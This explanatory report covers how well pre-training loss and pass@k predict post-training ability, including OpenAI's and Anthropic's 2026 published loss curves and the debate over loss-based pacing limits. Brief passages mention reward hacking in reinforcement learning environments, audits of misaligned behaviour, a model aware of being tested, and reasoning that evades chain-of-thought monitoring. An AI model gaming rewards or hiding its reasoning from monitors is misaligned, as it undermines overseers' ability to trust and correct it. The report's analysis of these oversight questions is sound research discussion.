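Qi and colleagues partly confirmed the result with PPO. They fine-tuned a model on 100,000 examples for between 1 and 32 epochs. Its mathematics scores levelled off at about 8 epochs, its scores on other tasks peaked at 2 to 4, and the gain from reinforcement learning shrank as fine-tuning continued. A smaller gain would be harmless if the model were already closer to its best possible score, so the lower final scores of the Mistral and Qwen3 models are stronger evidence that too much fine-tuning does damage.

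### Pass@k and tests of judgement

Two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much reinforcement learning can improve them. Suppose that one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 40 per cent of the time. The first has the higher pass@1, 50 against 40 per cent, but its pass@64 is also 50 per cent, whereas the second's is almost 100 per cent. Reinforcement learning can make the second model's successes more frequent on every problem, but it has no correct solutions to reinforce on the problems that the first model never solves.

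To estimate pass@k, researchers let the model make $n$ attempts at each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With four attempts and one success, pass@2 is $1 - 3/6$, or 50 per cent. Kang and colleagues used 256 attempts per problem, which takes far more compute than calculating a validation loss. They also measured pass@64 and the final accuracy on the same benchmarks, which gave pass@64 an advantage over the loss on held-out solutions.

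Pass@k also helps predict results when it is measured before any fine-tuning. When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in pre-training, a higher pass@k beforehand generally went with a higher pass@k afterwards. A model trained on only 4 billion tokens improved from about 2 to 18 per cent on school mathematics problems. But some runs from checkpoints with between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and the team left these runs out of its main results. Pass@k can't predict which runs will fail, because runs that differ only in seed start from the same checkpoint.

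The experiments also support the idea that fine-tuning makes answers less varied. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning with one solution per problem, it still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

Pre-training loss and pass@k partly measure the same thing. In the chess experiments, pre-training loss explained 77 per cent of the variation in pass@1 after fine-tuning and 89 per cent in pass@16. A model with a low loss spreads its probability over the moves that people play, so the right move is likely to be among its attempts even if the model doesn't rate it most likely.

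Pass@k requires answers that a program can check. For open-ended tasks, *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether a base model can recognise a good answer. One language model wrote an answer that met every item on a list of criteria, then a version of similar length that violated some of them. A second language model checked both. The resulting 28,683 pairs cover medical advice, law and finance, complex instructions and creative writing. For each pair, the base model is given two worked examples and has to choose the better answer.

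Researchers tested 16 base models with between 4 billion and about a trillion parameters, and compared their scores with how well the instruction-tuned versions did on open-ended benchmarks. The correlations were above 0.90, but scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, correlated only weakly with results on the medical benchmark.

This test resembles preference accuracy, which was a poor predictor of the quality of a model's answers during DPO. But DPO trains a model to rank pairs, whereas the base models had not been trained to rank these pairs. The correlation also comes from comparing models of very different sizes and families, so it doesn't show that the test can be used to identify the better of two similar checkpoints.

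The score may also depend on how well a base model handles the format. A model that could not tell the answers apart should score 50 per cent by guessing, but Qwen2.5-7B scored between 39 and 44 per cent in all four areas, even on pairs with the most violations. Familiarity with questions and instructions could therefore explain part of the correlation, since it would help a model both in this test and after instruction tuning.

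Li and colleagues also put three of the base models through the same reinforcement learning on medical questions, which removes the differences between companies' post-training methods. As predicted, Qwen2.5-14B came first, followed by Qwen3-4B and then Qwen2.5-7B. The test had correctly ranked Qwen3-4B above Qwen2.5-7B, an older model with nearly twice as many parameters. With only three models, however, a random ranking would be right one time in six.

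## Published loss and capability figures for commercial models

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published pre-training losses that they had kept secret for years. In both companies' figures, the newest models have much lower losses and much higher capability scores than the 2024 models. But some models with nearly equal losses have very different scores, mainly because they received different amounts of reinforcement learning.

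### OpenAI's loss series

On 22 November, Pachocki released the log-perplexity of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code from the company's own software. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of OpenAI's and Anthropic's charts by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Machine Heart).

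Pachocki describes a base model as a compressor. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text in fewer bits. It needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which the model gave probability $p$. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 nats corresponds to 1.30 bits per token, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 nats corresponds to 1.10 bits. If the two models use the same tokeniser, a program using GPT-6.2 Astra could store the same code in about 16 per cent less space. Pachocki thinks the many techniques that make AI systems useful mostly harness the intelligence that this simple process produces.

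According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki argues for loss as a common measure because one number covers a wide range of abilities and does not saturate as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and to expect further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

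Predicting which abilities will appear at a given loss is much harder than predicting the loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that collects reactions to the release, includes an objection from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on the chart.

OpenAI's chart also plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute. Without the compute figures, outsiders can't tell whether the models follow a scaling law.

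### The acceleration in 2026

Two days after the release, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fits the trend with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times.

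At the earlier rate, the fall of 0.143 from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken six and a half years. If the recent rate continued from the unreleased model's loss of 0.732, OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four months. However, the earlier rate is an average over an uneven period. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes that it then changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

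A scaling law with fixed constants would predict a slowdown. If $L = E + kC^{-\alpha}$ and $C$ is compute, then

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = \alpha\,(L-E)\,\frac{d\log C}{dt}.$$

As the loss approaches its floor $E$, steady growth in compute brings smaller and smaller improvements. For the loss to fall 7.1 times faster, $\log C$ would have to grow more than 7.1 times faster. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would now have to grow about 19,000-fold a year. Larger training runs can't explain such a change, so if the measurements are sound, OpenAI must have improved its algorithms or data.

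Anthropic's experience supports this explanation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, says that advances in algorithms have contributed so much that pre-training loss is now a far better indicator of a model's ability than total training compute. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations each. 机器之心 reports both statements.

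A change in the training data could also lower this loss more than it improves general ability. OpenAI's test set contains only code, so a model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, would predict it better. Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of validation text could reverse a comparison between two training datasets. OpenAI did not release a second series of losses on ordinary prose, which would show whether the acceleration is general.

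According to 机器之心, METR found no matching acceleration in capability scores. The conversion between loss and capability therefore seems unstable. This doesn't prove that the improvement is confined to code, because capability scores have their own scale, and a loss that falls seven times faster need not make a score rise seven times faster.

### The capability index

Both METR and Anthropic compared loss with versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI created to combine many benchmarks into one score. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together. Averaging raw benchmark results would be misleading because nobody tests every model on every benchmark and some benchmarks are much harder than others.

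A common form of the method, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied to mathematics questions, gives the probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly as

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. $\sigma$ is the logistic function used in the preference losses. A fitting program sets $\theta_i$, $b_j$ and $a_j$ to match the recorded results as closely as possible. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

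For example, on an invented test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1 per point, a model with an ability of 127 would get 21 per cent of the answers right, and one with an ability of 149 would get 71 per cent. The same gap of 22 points would make little difference to the scores on a test that is far too easy or too hard for both models.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, which uses both internal and external benchmarks. AECI scores are not interchangeable with public ECI scores. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 scores 174.6 on AECI but 164 on the public index. Lee also reports a difference that the overall score does not show: GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trails it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

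### Equal losses, unequal scores

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, replied to Pachocki and released Anthropic's own losses, going back to Claude 1. Kaplan used the following models to show that loss and capability can diverge. 机器之心 lists their values:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
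| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses of GPT and Claude models can't be compared because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A Claude loss of 0.279 therefore doesn't mean that Claude predicts text three times as well as GPT-4o.

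OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Across the three Claude Sonnet models, scores rose 10.5 points between June 2024 and February 2025 with no visible change in loss.

These examples come from a period when pre-training losses barely changed. The relation looks much stronger over a wider range of losses. Across the four OpenAI models in the table, the correlation between loss and score is close to zero. Adding GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761 and a score of 176.4, changes it to −0.88. With so few models, both correlations are weak evidence about OpenAI's models in general, but the difference illustrates how strongly such correlations depend on the range of models included.

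Anthropic's models from 2026 also show a close relation:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The correlation between loss and score is −0.95, and each fall of 0.01 in the loss went with a gain of about 5.6 points. However, Opus 5.5 had a higher loss than the August internal model and still scored higher. The correlation is also weaker evidence for the effect of loss than it seems, because Anthropic was improving its reinforcement learning during the same months.

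Anthropic's loss curve has steepened less than OpenAI's. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 (0.313) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It fell 2.4 times as fast, at a rate of about 0.043 a year, between Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250) and the internal model of November. Both rates use only the first and last model of each period, and the later rate depends heavily on the unreleased models.

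### Gains from reinforcement learning

Developers measure pre-training loss on the base model, so it can't reflect anything they do to the model after pre-training. If a company trained two products from one base model, both would have the same pre-training loss, however much they differed in ability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly equal losses, as one would expect if they had the same base model or very similar ones.

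*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained o1 and o3, mostly on problems with checkable answers, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Some of the gain came from the extra computation this reasoning uses for each answer. Epoch AI notes that developers introduced reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within a few months of each other, so the published scores can't show how much each contributed.

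Epoch AI compared how well several curves fit four measures of progress. On three of them, including its capabilities index, the best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks that allow five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Capability scores may therefore exaggerate how much reinforcement learning has improved models at tasks that are harder to check.

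The timing of the improvements supports the same conclusion. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models. Anthropic's progress showed a similar change only in late 2025, which may mean that it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning later. OpenAI's pre-training loss, however, stayed flat in 2024 and began to fall quickly only in 2026.

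The commercial figures compare the loss from one stage of training with ability after a different stage, and neither company's series includes a preference loss. They are therefore not evidence about the loss in direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues compared with the quality of answers after the same stage. The reinforcement learning behind most of the gains also used checkable problems, not pairs of answers that people had ranked, so GPT-4.5 and o3 don't show that preference training breaks the link between a loss and the performance it is meant to improve.

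The published figures for commercial models don't contradict the controlled experiments, in which pre-training loss was a good predictor of results after reinforcement learning. The researchers gave every model the same later training or accounted for differences in the amount, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic changed the later training from one model to the next, along with much else. A lower loss may well have made each later stage more effective, but the figures for finished models can't show by how much.

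Loss is probably a better guide to what a model can do without written reasoning than with it. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity are better, after fine-tuning, at solving problems without a visible chain of thought. This makes sense because a base model predicts each token of the test text without first writing out any reasoning. OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's measured perplexity. Long written reasoning can therefore raise benchmark scores without changing the loss.

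### Doubts about the measurements

OpenAI's earlier and later losses may not be strictly comparable. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokeniser, and GPT-4o introduced o200k, which has a vocabulary about twice as large. Mowshowitz is concerned that the chart may not correct for this change. If the larger vocabulary split the test code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model that predicted the whole text as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. This could account for some of the apparent standstill between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. However, the tokeniser changed in 2024, so it can't explain the break in 2026.

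The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small. Every model faces the same test code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the losses in the same direction. The gap of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 could still easily be noise, but the gap of 0.143 between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra probably isn't. However, a small sample can't rule out that newer models have become unusually good at the particular kind of code it contains.

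The capability scores have their own bias, which favours Claude in comparisons between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration, but tested OpenAI's models as the public can use them. This bias doesn't affect Kaplan's main examples, since each compares models from a single company.

### The dispute over limits based on loss

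Pachocki published the figures as part of a proposal for slowing AI development. Developers would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. He acknowledged that losses are hard to compare between companies, are only distantly related to tests of specific dangers, and do not reflect advances made after pre-training, and that nobody knows how low they can go.

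Kaplan shares the aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and calls loss "an excellent research tool". But he argues that a limit based on loss would have three drawbacks. The first is that it would not account for reinforcement learning, so it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) also reports.

The second is that developers could make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, since customers don't pay for a low pre-training loss. For instance, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training or add other objectives. They could do this without intending to cheat. In experiments by Yano and colleagues, models trained without lowering the learning rate had a higher loss after pre-training but better scores after fine-tuning. Making a capability index look worse is harder,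 because a company would have to weaken its product or lie about its results.

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. He also compared four Claude models that had entered post-training at the same time. Those with larger base models scored lower for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested.

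The link between low loss and unwritten reasoning supports Pachocki's position. If better base models can do more without a visible chain of thought, a limit on loss would also help keep their reasoning open to inspection. Kaplan agrees that unwritten reasoning is a risk, but expects the models that monitor other models to improve with pre-training too. He would track loss together with capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would also have outside evaluators work within the companies to test unreleased models, and have developers wait before using new models for research.

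The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the proposal to slow AI development by limiting pre-training perplexity, but prefers other ways of slowing it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit.

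Larsen and colleagues also show how easily a developer could manipulate the number. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite. A less obvious trick would be to give one token in every 1,000 a probability of $e^{-100}$, which would add about 0.1 to the average loss. They expect auditors to notice crude tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They worry more about cases where it is unclear what counts as manipulation, such as a new tokeniser or a training objective other than next-token prediction. They think comparing companies would be less difficult, because a third party could create a shared test set.

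Larsen and colleagues mainly worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If the limit ended or a company broke it, these discoveries could suddenly increase capability, and others could steal them in the meantime. They would therefore restrict research on pre-training algorithms as well as the training of new models. They still favour the limit without the research restrictions, because it would gain time and set a standard that developers could improve.
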